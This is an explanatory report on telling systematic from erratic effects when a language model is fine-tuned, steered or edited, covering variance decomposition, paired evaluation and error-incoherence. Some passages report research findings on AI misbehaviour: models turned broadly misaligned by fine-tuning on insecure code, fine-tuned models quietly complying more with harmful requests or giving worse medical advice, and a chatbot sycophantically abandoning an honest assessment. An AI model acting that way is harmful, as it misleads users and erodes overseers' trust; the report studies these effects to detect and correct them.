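# Separating Systematic Effects from Erratic Ones When a Language Model's Behavior Is Changed

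## Three ways to change a model, and two questions about the result

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After the original training, developers usually change the model further to fit it to a task, alter its manner or correct its mistakes. Any such deliberate change is an *intervention*, and the model before it is the *base model*. Interventions often change more than the developers intended. Part of the change goes in the same direction each time someone repeats the measurement or the intervention. Another part looks like scattered damage, and separating the two takes some care with both statistics and wording.

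Suppose a company runs a general-purpose chat model and finds it too breezy. People ask about mixing medicines or signing a lease and get cheerful, confident answers. The company wants a more cautious model, one that mentions risks, admits doubt and sends people to a doctor or a lawyer when a lot is at stake. (The company and its numbers are fictional.) Its engineers have three tools, and understanding how they differ requires knowing what can be changed inside a model.

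### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A model's *weights* are the numbers set during training, often billions of them, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, which depend on the prompt.

Most current language models are *transformers*, a design in which text passes through a stack of layers. For each token the model keeps a list of numbers, hundreds long in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, and every layer adds something to that list. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the *residual stream*. It starts as the token's embedding, the list of numbers that stands for the token before any processing. A typical layer then makes two additions. Its attention part brings in information from other positions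 in the text, and its multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer ℓ, leaving out a rescaling step, as

h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

where h_0 is the embedding. Since layers only add, whatever enters the stream at one layer remains available to the later ones unless one of them cancels it. That is convenient for anyone who wants to insert something. It is also a reason to expect side effects, because all the later layers take their input from the same stream, and a change meant for one computation reaches the others too.

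### Fine-tuning, steering and editing

*Fine-tuning* is further training on new examples. The company's engineers collect several thousand conversations in which an assistant behaves as carefully as they would like. A training program runs the model on each conversation, measures how much probability the model gave to the tokens that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, write the new weights as θ = θ_0 + τ, where θ_0 is the original weights and τ is the difference, called the *weight delta*. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a variant that needs fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that add to them. Both variants make the conversations more probable without singling out caution, so if the conversations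 also happen to be long, formal and free of numbers, the model can pick up those habits as well.

*Steering* leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the model runs. The engineers could write pairs of texts, one careful and one careless, run the model on both and record the residual stream at some chosen layer. The usual recipe is a difference of means:

v = (mean activation on careful texts) − (mean activation on careless texts)

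If the stream had only two numbers, with a mean of (3, 1) on careful texts and (1, 2) on careless ones, the *steering vector* v would be (2, −1). The program then replaces h with h + αv at that layer each time it produces a token. The multiplier α is the *dose*. A dose of 0.5 would add (1, −0.5), and a dose of 0 would leave the base model unchanged. Barez and colleagues sketch a use close to the company's. In their example, a medical chatbot tells a user who fainted to go to the hospital, then gives in when the user insists that it was only stress. A vector built from pairs of texts, one that keeps to an honest assessment and one that abandons it to please, should make the chatbot less likely to give in.

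*Model editing* changes only a small part of the weights, and it suits facts better than dispositions. Suppose the company's model gives an outdated daily limit for a painkiller. An editor first looks for the layer that the wrong answer depends on. One way is to add noise to the prompt until the model no longer gives the wrong answer, then restore the original activations one layer at a time and see which restoration brings the answer back. The editor then calculates a small change to a weight matrix in that layer, W → W + ΔW, so that the model responds to the prompt with the new limit. According to Barez and colleagues, early algorithms for computing ΔW substantially harmed a model's general abilities, and recent ones have largely reduced that harm.

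Changing a model's weights and changing its activations can have similar effects. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, show that for small changes, altering an MLP's input and altering its weights shift its output in nearly the same way. The expressions for the two shifts differ by one term, which comes from the weights of the MLP's last step. When they trained adjustments to the stream at the end of each layer, they came within 0.2 to 0.9 percent of the accuracy of full fine-tuning while training 0.04 percent of the parameters. However, those adjustments could depend on the input, whereas a steering vector is the same for every prompt. Even learned adjustments don't fully match fine-tuning, because fine-tuning an MLP can rescale its contribution without changing the rest of the stream, while steering after the layer shifts both together. A side effect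 of fine-tuning is therefore a reason to look for the same side effect under steering, but not enough to conclude that it occurs there.

### Consistent or scattered, intended or unintended

The company chooses fine-tuning. On 500 everyday questions, the share of answers with a sensible warning rises from 40 to 65 percent. On arithmetic problems, the share of correct answers falls from 92 to 85 percent. A few replies are odd. For example, when someone asks for a synonym of "brisk", the model suggests seeing a physician.

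The engineers fine-tune the base model four more times, with the same conversations in a different order, to see which of these results recur. All five fine-tuned models give more warnings than the base model and are worse at arithmetic, but only one refers people with vocabulary questions to a doctor. The models also differ in which questions they answer with a warning. When asked about mixing two cleaning products, three give a warning and two don't.

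| | Intended | Unintended |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistent across training runs** | All five models give more warnings on average | All five models do worse at arithmetic |
| **Scattered across training runs** | Which risky questions gain a warning differs from model to model | One model answers a vocabulary question with medical advice |

The upper row holds *directional effects*, changes that keep the same sign when someone repeats the measurement or the intervention. The lower row holds *scatter*, variation around the average. The term means little unless we specify what the variation is across. Here it is across training runs, but it could also be across prompts or repeated answers to a single prompt. The right-hand column holds *side effects*, changes that the intervention was not meant to make.

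People who sort such results into "signal" and "noise" generally have in mind the upper-left and lower-right cells of this table, the rise in caution and the strange remark about physicians. This leaves out the other two cells. If the engineers classify the arithmetic loss as noise, they will expect it to average out, but five hundred retrainings would only measure it more precisely. If they classify the warnings simply as signal, they overlook that the model won't reliably give one about cleaning products. *Degradation*, a loss of ability or fluency, can occur in either row, so it isn't a synonym for noise.

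The two distinctions also call for different evidence. Repeated testing can show whether a change is consistent, but not whether it was intended, because that depends on what the developers set out to do. Yoshida and colleagues include intent in their definition of "side-effect misalignment" as a change in safety-relevant behavior that is outside the explicit objective of the fine-tuning data and is found only when someone tests the finished model against its base.

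Real cases of consistent but unintended change are easy to find. The arithmetic loss has a counterpart in the "safety tax", which *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the drop in a model's average score on harmless reasoning problems after safety training, or zero if there is no drop. Because this definition discards gains, chance alone will produce a positive tax on average, so estimates from small tests need care. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a reasoning model on two safety datasets, better safety went with larger losses in general ability. Two datasets are weak evidence, but a loss that grows with the intended effect does not look like random damage. The survey goes further and defines the sacrifice as inevitable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues more cautiously that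 such losses appear under particular training and evaluation protocols, and that researchers should measure them instead of assuming them. The cautious view seems better, since an effect can recur under one training recipe and disappear under another.

Other side effects are much further from the training data. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) cites two findings by Betley and colleagues. Fine-tuning on insecure computer code made models broadly misaligned on prompts unrelated to code, and fine-tuning on outdated bird names made them behave in other ways as if they were from the 19th century. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering affects 67 behaviors in three models and found that side effects were common and structured.

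Steering can also produce the effect in the lower left cell, which is intended but uneven. Barez and colleagues report that vectors built from one dataset often work less well on related but distinct tasks, so the effect varies from task to task.

Unintended changes are hard to find because nobody has a test ready for a change they didn't expect. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) automate the search in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They group prompts by topic and collect answers to the same prompts from the base model and the changed one. A separate language model compares a sample of these answers, typically 20 pairs, and proposes one difference in plain words. A judge model that is not told which model wrote each answer then scores new answers against the proposal. They keep the proposal only if the scores separate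 the two models better than chance, after correcting for the number of proposals tested.

On a bank of personality prompts, about 108 of 135 proposals survived for a model retrained on another model's reasoning, against about 41 of 135 for a knowledge edit, which fits the idea that the edit is the smaller intervention. On prompts designed to elicit stereotypes, the order reversed, with about 25 of 50 for the retrained model and 37 of 50 for the edit. How much change an audit finds evidently depends on the prompts as well as the intervention. The procedure establishes consistency only across prompts for one pair of models, so a second training run might produce different behavior.

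### Why the division matters

One practical reason is that a consistent loss has a direction, which a developer can work against. At each training step, Sun and colleagues compute the direction to move the weights to improve safety and the direction to improve reasoning. Where the two conflict, they remove the component of the safety step that opposes reasoning, so that to a first approximation the step no longer reduces reasoning ability. They report better safety without a loss of general reasoning, on models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. The company could try the same with caution and arithmetic. This wouldn't work for the vocabulary question, because the other four models share no error to correct. The company would have to train several models and pick one, or combine them.

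Safety is another reason. Yoshida and colleagues collected 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, a public repository, whose training tasks were not necessarily related to safety. They ran the models on 1,523 safety-related test items, scored each answer from 1 to 5 for compliance with harmful requests, and subtracted the base model's average score. Their motivating example is a customer-support model that was trained on ordinary dialogue and may have become less likely to refuse harmful requests without anyone noticing. If that change is consistent across training runs, one warning is enough for every company that uses the same recipe. If it varies from run to run, each model needs its own test, because a reassuring average over many models is weak evidence about the one a company deploys. An average over prompts can also mislead, since a model that refuses more on half the prompts and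 less on the other half may show no shift.

Another question is whether the intervention caused the change, and which part of the intervention did. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue in a position paper, *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, that nobody can answer this by studying the changed model alone, because whatever an analyst finds there may already have been in the base model. They want explanations to cover the model before, the intervention and the model after, and to account for the difference between the two models.

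In their demonstration, they fine-tuned a small model, with 0.5 billion parameters, on harmful medical advice. As a placebo, they fine-tuned another copy in the same way on correct medical advice. On 93 prompts describing emergencies, the base model recommended urgent care 29 percent of the time. The harmful advice lowered that rate by 8.6 to 29.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval). The placebo's change was not significant, with an interval from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 18.3. This interval is too wide to show that the correct advice had no effect. But it does not overlap with the interval for the harmful advice, which is good evidence that the content of that advice lowered the rate, rather than fine-tuning itself.

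The comparison with the base model also changed what they saw inside the fine-tuned model. They calculated how much each word of a sample prompt influenced the answer. When they looked only at the fine-tuned model, "headache" had the most influence. Subtracting the base model's values showed that the influence of "mild" had increased the most, and this was true in all three training runs they tried. They also broke the activations down into recognizable concepts. Of the 20 concepts that had changed most, eight had become weaker. None of these eight was among the 20 most active in the fine-tuned model, so an analyst without the base model would have had no reason to look at them.

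Ciaperoni and colleagues consider the objection that careful testing is enough and explanation adds little. They reply that tests describe a shift but don't predict the next one or show how to undo this one. The objection has some force for the narrower job of deciding whether a change is consistent, because that is done with the three training runs and the placebo, which are both tests. Explanation is useful for undoing a change. After comparing the two models layer by layer, the team inserted the base model's activations at the third-to-last layer into the fine-tuned model as it ran. The urgent-care rate rose by 11.8 points, while the same procedure produced no significant rise in the placebo.

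## The arithmetic of an average shift and its scatter

The company's five fine-tuned models all gave more warnings on average, but their responses to individual questions differed. The average change and the scatter around it are easy to calculate, but deciding how much of the change is systematic is harder because it depends on which differences one counts as repeatable.

### Splitting the squared change

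Suppose the engineers score answers for caution on a scale from 0 to 100. They put the same prompts to the base model and to one fine-tuned model, several times each, because both models pick their tokens partly at random. For prompt i and repetition j, the change is

d(i,j) = score after − score before

Write m_i for the average change on prompt i over very many repetitions, and m for the average of the m_i over all prompts. Any single change is then a sum:

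d(i,j) = m + (m_i − m) + (d(i,j) − m_i)

Here m is the overall shift, m_i − m is the departure of prompt i from that shift, and d(i,j) − m_i is the luck of one repetition. Now square both sides and average, first over the repetitions of each prompt and then over prompts. The squaring also produces cross-products, but these average to zero. Luck averages to zero within a prompt, so its product with anything that is constant for that prompt does too. The departures average to zero across prompts, which removes their product with m. What remains is

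mean of d² = m² + variance of m_i between prompts + average variance within prompts

The two variances add up to the total variance of d, by the *law of total variance*. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies the same law to ordinary test scores, treating each score as the question's mean plus a random part that averages to zero.

In a hypothetical set of ten prompts, caution rises by 10 points on each of the eight about medicines and falls by 20 on each of the two about leases. Repeated runs of the same prompt vary around its value with a standard deviation of 5.

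- The mean is (8 × 10 − 2 × 20) / 10 = +4, and its square is 16.
- The medicine prompts are 6 points above the mean and the lease prompts 24 below it, so the variance between prompts is (8 × 36 + 2 × 576) / 10 = 144.
- The variance within prompts is 5² = 25.

The mean squared change is 16 + 144 + 25 = 185. If only the mean counts as systematic, the systematic share is 16/185, or about 9 percent. If repeatable effects on particular prompts count as well, it is 160/185, or about 86 percent.

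Both figures are correct. The mean matters to someone who wants to know whether the new model is more cautious in general, but the 9 percent figure shows that the mean describes individual prompts badly. A tenant who asks about a lease gets a less careful answer nearly every time, and an engineer who treats the variance between prompts as noise will miss this, the fine-tuning's most harmful effect.

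The share also depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Without the two lease prompts, the mean would be 10, the variance between prompts would be zero, and the mean's share would be 100/125, or 80 percent. Reporting the parts in points is safer: a mean of +4, a standard deviation of 12 between prompts, and a standard deviation of 5 between repetitions. The same caution applies to error-incoherence, the share of a model's total error due to variance between repeated attempts.

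Real tests can also have equal averages but different splits in their scatter. In *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a set of language models averaged about 83 percent on each of two tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one on whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent on the table problems than on the logic task when they answered the same question again, but their success varied more from question to question.

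### Why squared averages come out too large

The calculation so far used the true m_i, which nobody has. The engineers have an average of n repetitions, which equals m_i plus an error e. If single repetitions have variance σ², then e has mean zero and variance σ²/n. The square of the measured average is

(m_i + e)² = m_i² + 2·m_i·e + e²

The middle term averages to zero, but e² can't be negative and averages σ²/n, so the squared average is too large by that amount. In the ten-prompt example, the repeatable part comes out at 160 + 25/n instead of 160. With five repetitions that is 165. With one repetition it is 185, which is the whole squared change, so all the luck is counted as repeatable. If the fine-tuning had done nothing, five repetitions would still give a repeatable part of 5.

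Adding more prompts doesn't reduce the excess, because each prompt contributes the same amount on average. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) checked this on a set of mathematics problems with 1,000 real answers per question. When the variance between questions was estimated from only five of those answers per question, without correction, the typical error was 70 percent, even with 2,000 questions.

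One correction is to estimate σ² from the repetitions and subtract σ²/n. Another is to multiply each repetition only by other repetitions. Independent errors average to zero when multiplied together, so no excess builds up. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020) use this second method for brain recordings in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*. For a single average, the two methods give the same number. Suppose two repetitions of a prompt give changes of +6 and −2. Their average is 2, and its square is 4. Their sample variance is 32, so the first method subtracts 32/2 = 16 and gives 4 − 16 = −12. The second method multiplies 6 by −2, which also gives −12.

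When the true value of a square is zero, an unbiased estimate of it must sometimes be negative. Rounding the negative estimates up to zero before averaging over prompts brings the bias back. The correction also makes the estimate less stable. According to Diedrichsen and colleagues, the part of its variance that comes from noise multiplied by noise grows by a factor of n/(n − 1), where n is the number of repetitions. That part doubles with two repetitions but grows by only about 5% with twenty.

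The bias causes the most trouble in comparisons because it grows with measurement noise. If the company tests one model with three repetitions and another with thirty, the first will seem to have stronger prompt-specific effects even if the two are equally erratic. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated recordings of pure noise in which neighboring conditions had slightly correlated errors. Uncorrected distances favored one of two theories of the brain area in about 77 percent of the simulations, while corrected distances favored each theory half the time.

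Doctors face the same problem when they ask whether a drug works better for some patients than others. In *The analysis of continuous data from n-of-1 trials using paired cycles*, Senn (2024) analyzes a simulated asthma trial in which 12 patients took two treatments in turn, most of them three times. The average advantage of one treatment was about 195 milliliters of breath, with individual patients' averages ranging from 50 to 348. Those averages have a variance of 9,895, but the variation from one round of treatment to the next would by itself produce a variance of about 10,000. Subtracting the second figure from the first leaves no variance to attribute to differences between patients.

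*Estimating Heterogeneous Effects* (2024) points out, in the context of economics, that the variance of noisy estimates overstates the variance of the true effects. Repeating the comparison on the same unit solves this problem. *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* explains that repeated trials on each patient make it possible to separate differences in how patients respond from other sources of variation. Repetition is easy with a language model because it can answer the same prompt again with no memory of its previous attempt.

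### Why the same prompts belong on both sides

Prompts differ a great deal before anyone intervenes. The base model might score 80 for caution on a question about mixing medicines and 20 on one about a lease. If a_i is the base model's average score on prompt i, then

score before = a_i + luck

score after = a_i + m_i + luck

Subtracting one from the other removes a_i. In terms of variances, with "Cov" for the covariance, which measures how far two scores rise and fall together,

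Var(after − before) = Var(after) + Var(before) − 2·Cov(after, before)

Suppose a_i has a standard deviation of 20 across prompts and is unrelated to m_i. Testing the base model on ten prompts and the fine-tuned model on ten others would give the difference between their averages a standard error of 9.8 points. Using the same ten prompts for both gives 4.1. (The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it would reach with unlimited data.)

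Pairing helps more when the two models tend to do badly on the same questions. If both sets of scores vary equally, a correlation of 0.5 between them halves the variance of the difference. The correlation between a base model and its fine-tuned copy will usually be higher than that, unless the intervention is drastic. Wang gives figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, when models solve about half of them. With separate samples of problems, a difference must reach about 11 percentage points to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. Pairing lowers this to about 8, and also averaging over many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

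Pairing doesn't remove the random variation among answers to the same prompt. The fifth answer before the intervention is independent of the fifth answer after it, so their variances add. In the example, variances of 12.5 before and 12.5 after give the within-prompt variance of 25.

Pairing removes only part of a scorer's bias. It cancels a judge's general strictness, which is the same before and after the intervention, but not a preference that the intervention satisfies. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulated language models rating learners' English from 0 to 5, with a built-in preference for long answers. The ratings agreed well with each other and with human raters, and none of the usual statistics revealed the preference. It appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human ratings with the length of the answers. If the company's fine-tuned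 model now writes longer answers, a judge with this preference would give it consistently higher scores for caution, partly because of the added length.

### These ten prompts, or prompts in general

The +4 is reliable as an average for these ten prompts. With one repetition each, its standard error is √(25/10), or 1.6 points, and more repetitions would shrink that toward zero. As an estimate for all prompts of this kind, its standard error is √((144 + 25)/10), or 4.1. Repeating the same prompts indefinitely would only lower this to 3.8, because another sample of ten might as easily have included one or three lease prompts as two. NIST makes the same distinction between accuracy on a fixed benchmark and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and notes that two models may differ significantly on the first but not on the second.

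Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average shift of size δ at the 5 percent level,

n = 7.85 × (variance between prompts + variance within prompts / K) / δ²

where K is the number of answers per prompt from each model. For a shift of 4 points, the company needs 83 prompts with one answer each, and 71 even with unlimited answers. New prompts are clearly the better purchase here. With right-or-wrong scores the balance can be very different. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from about 13 percentage points to less than 8.

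The formula treats the prompts as a random sample, which they seldom are. Senn points out that patients in a trial aren't a random sample of any easily named population either, and recommends doing the calculation while remembering that it understates the uncertainty. That advice is sensible for prompts too. If the engineers wrote all ten in one afternoon, the calculation doesn't account for the kinds of question they didn't think of.

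### How random noise causes a consistent loss

A change that is as likely to push a test score up as down often doesn't average out, because the score may have more room to move in one direction than the other.

Imagine questions with two options. The model gives each option a score and chooses the higher one. Let the *margin* be the right option's score minus the wrong option's. The base model answers 80 percent of the questions correctly, with a margin of +1 on each of those and −1 on each of the others. An intervention then adds a random number to every margin, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A right answer turns wrong if the number is below −1, which has a probability of 15.9 percent. A wrong answer turns right if the number is above +1, with the same probability. So about 16 percent of answers flip in each group, but the first group is four times as large:

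right answers lost: 0.80 × 15.9 = 12.7 points

right answers gained: 0.20 × 15.9 = 3.2 points

Accuracy falls by about 9.5 points, to 70.5 percent, while the average margin stays at +0.6. A new draw of noise would flip different questions but cause nearly the same loss. On 1,000 questions, the loss would vary between draws with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. In this report's terms, which questions flip is scatter across draws, and the loss is a directional effect. When all margins are the same size, as here, the loss equals (2 × original accuracy − 1) × the flip rate, so it is zero at 50 percent accuracy and becomes a gain below that.

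The figure of 9.5 points assumes that there are only two options, that all margins are equally large, and that the noise is normal with a mean of zero, unrelated to the margin and independent from question to question. These are strong assumptions, and several can be checked against research on *compression*, which rounds or removes a model's weights so that it takes up less space or needs less computation to run.

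The zero-mean assumption fits compression well. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, perturbed 19 models in nine ways, including rounding, deleting weights and adding random noise. Where the two leading tokens had been close, the perturbation moved the leader down about as often as up (the median share of downward moves was 0.504). Fine-tuning and steering are meant to push in a particular direction, so their mean shift may not be zero. Felicio also shows that, for small perturbations, the number of changed decisions depends on how many margins lie close to zero, and the example is unrealistic in having none.

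Equal margins are a worse assumption. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, measured the gap in probability between a model's two most probable options on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the average gap was 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Wrong answers should therefore change more easily, and rounding to 4 bits did change 13.2 percent of them but only 5.0 percent of the right ones. This is a large part of why accuracy often barely changed in their experiments.

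In the two-option example, halving the margin of the wrong answers reduces the loss from 9.5 to 6.5 points. If the noise is also half as strong, the loss becomes a gain of 1.4 points, because the noise can then flip few right answers. So noise with a mean of zero can lower a score, raise it or leave it unchanged, and it will tend to have the same effect when repeated.

In *Bits or permutations?* (2026), two separate draws of random noise in the weights of a 1.7-billion-parameter model gave nearly the same score on a science test, 68.3 and 68.1 percent. Rounding the weights to 4 bits, an error of the same power, gave 79.9 percent. A smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, varied more between draws, with an overall accuracy of 38.6 percent under one and 33.4 percent under the other. One draw of weight noise affects all the questions together, so the calculation's assumption of independence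 may fail, and the loss can then vary more than the 1.2 points suggest.

### Which kind of scatter is larger in practice

Wang measured the split on a large scale. Wang calls the variance between questions *data noise*, the variance between answers to the same question *prediction noise*, and their sum *total noise*. In the ten-prompt example, the data noise is 144 and the prediction noise is 25. Calling the 144 noise makes sense to someone estimating an average over all possible questions, because the questions in the test were selected by chance, but it would make less sense to the tenant.

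Wang's method, *all-pairs comparison*, takes every pair of models that have answered the same test, subtracts their scores question by question and splits the variance of the differences. The full set has more than 100,000 pairs. The method compares pairs because a single error bar per model is not enough. Two similar models may differ very little from each other and a great deal from a third, and the covariance that pairing uses is different for each pair.

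The total noise turned out to be predictable from a model's accuracy, p. The variance of the difference on one question is usually close to p(1 − p), which is also the variance of a single right-or-wrong score. At 50 percent accuracy on 500 questions, this gives a standard error of about 2.2 points. Wang explains this with a simple theory in which two models of similar ability have the same chance of success on each question, and most questions are either very easy or very hard. All the variance in the difference then comes from randomness in the answers.

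Prediction noise was also usually larger than data noise in Wang's measurements. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. In a comparison of two training runs that began from the same checkpoint, tested on software repairs, it was about a sixth. In that case, averaging 36 answers per problem would shrink the total standard error to about a quarter of the standard error from prediction noise with one answer per problem. This is probably the most relevant of Wang's examples, because a modified model and its base model also share a starting point. It suggests that when the two disagree on a question after one attempt each, the disagreement will often disappear if they are asked again.

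The main exception is *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its tokens. On a test about the behavior of short programs, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total noise was similar. Miller's arithmetic explains why. Suppose the model's chance of being right on a set of true-or-false questions is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the variance within them 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so the variance within questions falls to zero and the variance between them rises to 1/4. An engineer who sets the temperature to zero to remove noise will therefore find every difference repeatable, even on questions where the model's answer was nearly a coin toss.

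Wang's results come from right-or-wrong scores, which are noisy by nature, and mostly from pairs of separately developed models. An intervention like the one in the example, which moves some prompts up and others down, could easily have more variance between prompts than within them, so the company would have to measure both.

### What a repetition lets one conclude

Repeating a measurement under the same conditions does not show how much the result would vary under different ones. Differences caused by the conditions stay the same from run to run, so they look like signal until someone varies the conditions. In Kishore's simulation, five runs with the same model and the same wording of the instructions had a consistency between 0.91 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect. A comparable coefficient for a single rating fell to 0.74 when the choice of model and wording was counted as a source of error.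 Averaging five runs raised it only to 0.78, whereas four ratings from two models and two wordings gave 0.88.

Adding test items doesn't solve this either. Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that the choice of judge model contributed 43.8 percent of the variance in the average score on a safety test. If an analyst uses one judge and adds items, the calculated error bar shrinks but the judge's contribution remains, so the error bar misses the true value more and more often. The sources of variance that matter also differ between tasks. Prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5 percent of the variance in Messing's safety test. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), it accounted for 36 percent of the variance in originality, compared with 11 percent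 for repeated runs.

Treating a factor as fixed is legitimate if the conclusion is limited to the cases studied. When Kishore treats the three models as the only raters of interest, the coefficient for the full design rises from 0.93 to 0.98, but it then applies only to those three raters. Likewise, a company that will release one particular fine-tuned model can ignore the variation between training runs, but it has to account for that variation once it trains another model.

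| What varies | What stays the same | What the scatter measures | What one may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to one prompt | The prompt and both models | Luck in picking tokens | Whether the changed model really treats this prompt differently |
| Prompts | Both models | Differences in the effect from prompt to prompt | Whether this one changed model has shifted on average, for prompts like those in the sample |
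| Training runs | The base model, data and training recipe | Differences due to chance events in training | Whether the recipe produces the shift, or only one of the models made with it |
| Random vectors | The model, layer and dose | Differences between arbitrary pushes of equal size | Whether a steering vector does more than an arbitrary push, and whether arbitrary pushes have an average effect of their own |

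## Asking again: repeated answers and item-by-item comparison

Questioning the base model and the one fine-tuned copy the company already has would cost far less than four more rounds of fine-tuning. The engineers can ask the same question many times and see how much the answers vary. They can also ask each question on a long list once and count how many answers differ between the two models. Both tests help separate a consistent shift from random scatter in the one model that customers would use, though neither shows what another training run would produce.

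### Errors that repeat and errors that don't

A model that gets a question wrong may make the same mistake on every attempt or a different one each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured the balance between the two by splitting a model's error on each question into *bias*, which comes from its average answer being wrong, and *variance*, which comes from individual answers differing from that average.

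For multiple-choice questions they work with probabilities. Let f(c) be the probability that one attempt gives to option c. The average over attempts, f̄(c), is a geometric mean: average the logarithms of f(c), undo the logarithm, and rescale so that the options sum to 1. If y is the right option, then

mean of −log f(y) = −log f̄(y) + mean of KL(f̄ ‖ f)

The left side is the cross-entropy, a common measure of error. It is zero when every attempt puts all its probability on the right option. The first term on the right is the bias and the second is the variance. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(c) log(p(c)/q(c)), which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

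Suppose a question has two options, and a model gives the right one a probability of 0.9 on one attempt and 0.1 on the next. The geometric mean across the two attempts is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 for each option, which rescales to 0.5. With natural logarithms, the bias is 0.69 and the variance is 0.51, for a total error of 1.20. A second model that gives the right option 0.3 on both attempts also has a total error of 1.20, but all of it is bias.

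*Error-incoherence* is the variance summed over all questions, divided by the error summed over all questions. On this one question it is 42 percent for the first model and zero for the second.

Textbooks usually define bias and variance across training runs, but Hägele and colleagues keep the model fixed and vary the worked examples in the prompt and the random sampling of tokens. Random effects of training therefore count as bias. One of the company's five models answered a vocabulary question with medical advice. If it did so on all 30 attempts, the error would count entirely as bias under this method, even though the other four models never make it.

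### Longer reasoning, larger models and averaging

Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers per question. On two multiple-choice tests, GPQA (difficult science questions) and MMLU, they used ten random sets of worked examples and collected three answers with each set. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 and well behind today's best models. The models also did software repairs, scored by unit tests, and answered questions about topics such as being shut down. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to imitate an optimization algorithm.

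The clearest result is that error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. This held in every setting when the team sorted questions by average reasoning length. Harder questions might simply lead to longer reasoning, so the team also split the attempts at each question at its median length. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. But raising the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer, slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

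The effect of model size, by contrast, was mixed. On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest group error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, and that trend was noisy. In the optimization experiment, bias fell faster than variance as the transformers grew from 47,000 to 5 million parameters.

The team took 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and the bias did not change. The company can use averaging as a diagnostic, because an error that remains after averaging 32 answers is part of the model's typical answer.

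### From a model's errors to a change in them

All of this describes the errors of one model. To describe a change, the engineers have to run the same prompts before and after the intervention, with the same number of attempts, and compare bias with bias and variance with variance. Comparing only the two ratios can mislead them badly, and right-or-wrong scores show why. If a model succeeds on a share p of its attempts, then

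error = 1 − p

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

Dividing the variance by the error leaves p. For a single pass-or-fail item, such as one unit test in the software repairs, error-incoherence is simply the success rate. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the success rate on an arithmetic problem from 80 to 40 percent:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Bias²** | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| **Variance** | 0.16 | 0.24 |
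| **Error-incoherence** | 80% | 40% |

The model's answers vary more than before, though the last row alone could be misread as showing that the model had become more consistent. The ratio fell because the squared bias grew ninefold, while the variance grew by only half.

Caution has no answer key, so the engineers can use the base model's average score on the same prompt as the reference point instead. The bias term then becomes the squared shift away from the base model, which is one of the terms in the law of total variance's breakdown of a change. This version can't show whether a shift is an improvement, but it works for any behavior that someone can score.

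If the fine-tuned model reasons for longer, its answers may vary more for that reason alone. Comparing attempts of similar length would test this. But if fine-tuning made the reasoning longer, the resulting variance is still an effect of fine-tuning, and customers will still encounter it.

### Objections to error-incoherence

*The Hot Mess of AI* concludes more broadly from these results that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics attacked both the conclusion and the measure. In the forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) points out that the ratio can be high when there is hardly any error. For example, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of at least 99.9 percent, even though it is almost never wrong. A broken model that always gives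 the same answer scores zero and so counts as perfectly coherent.

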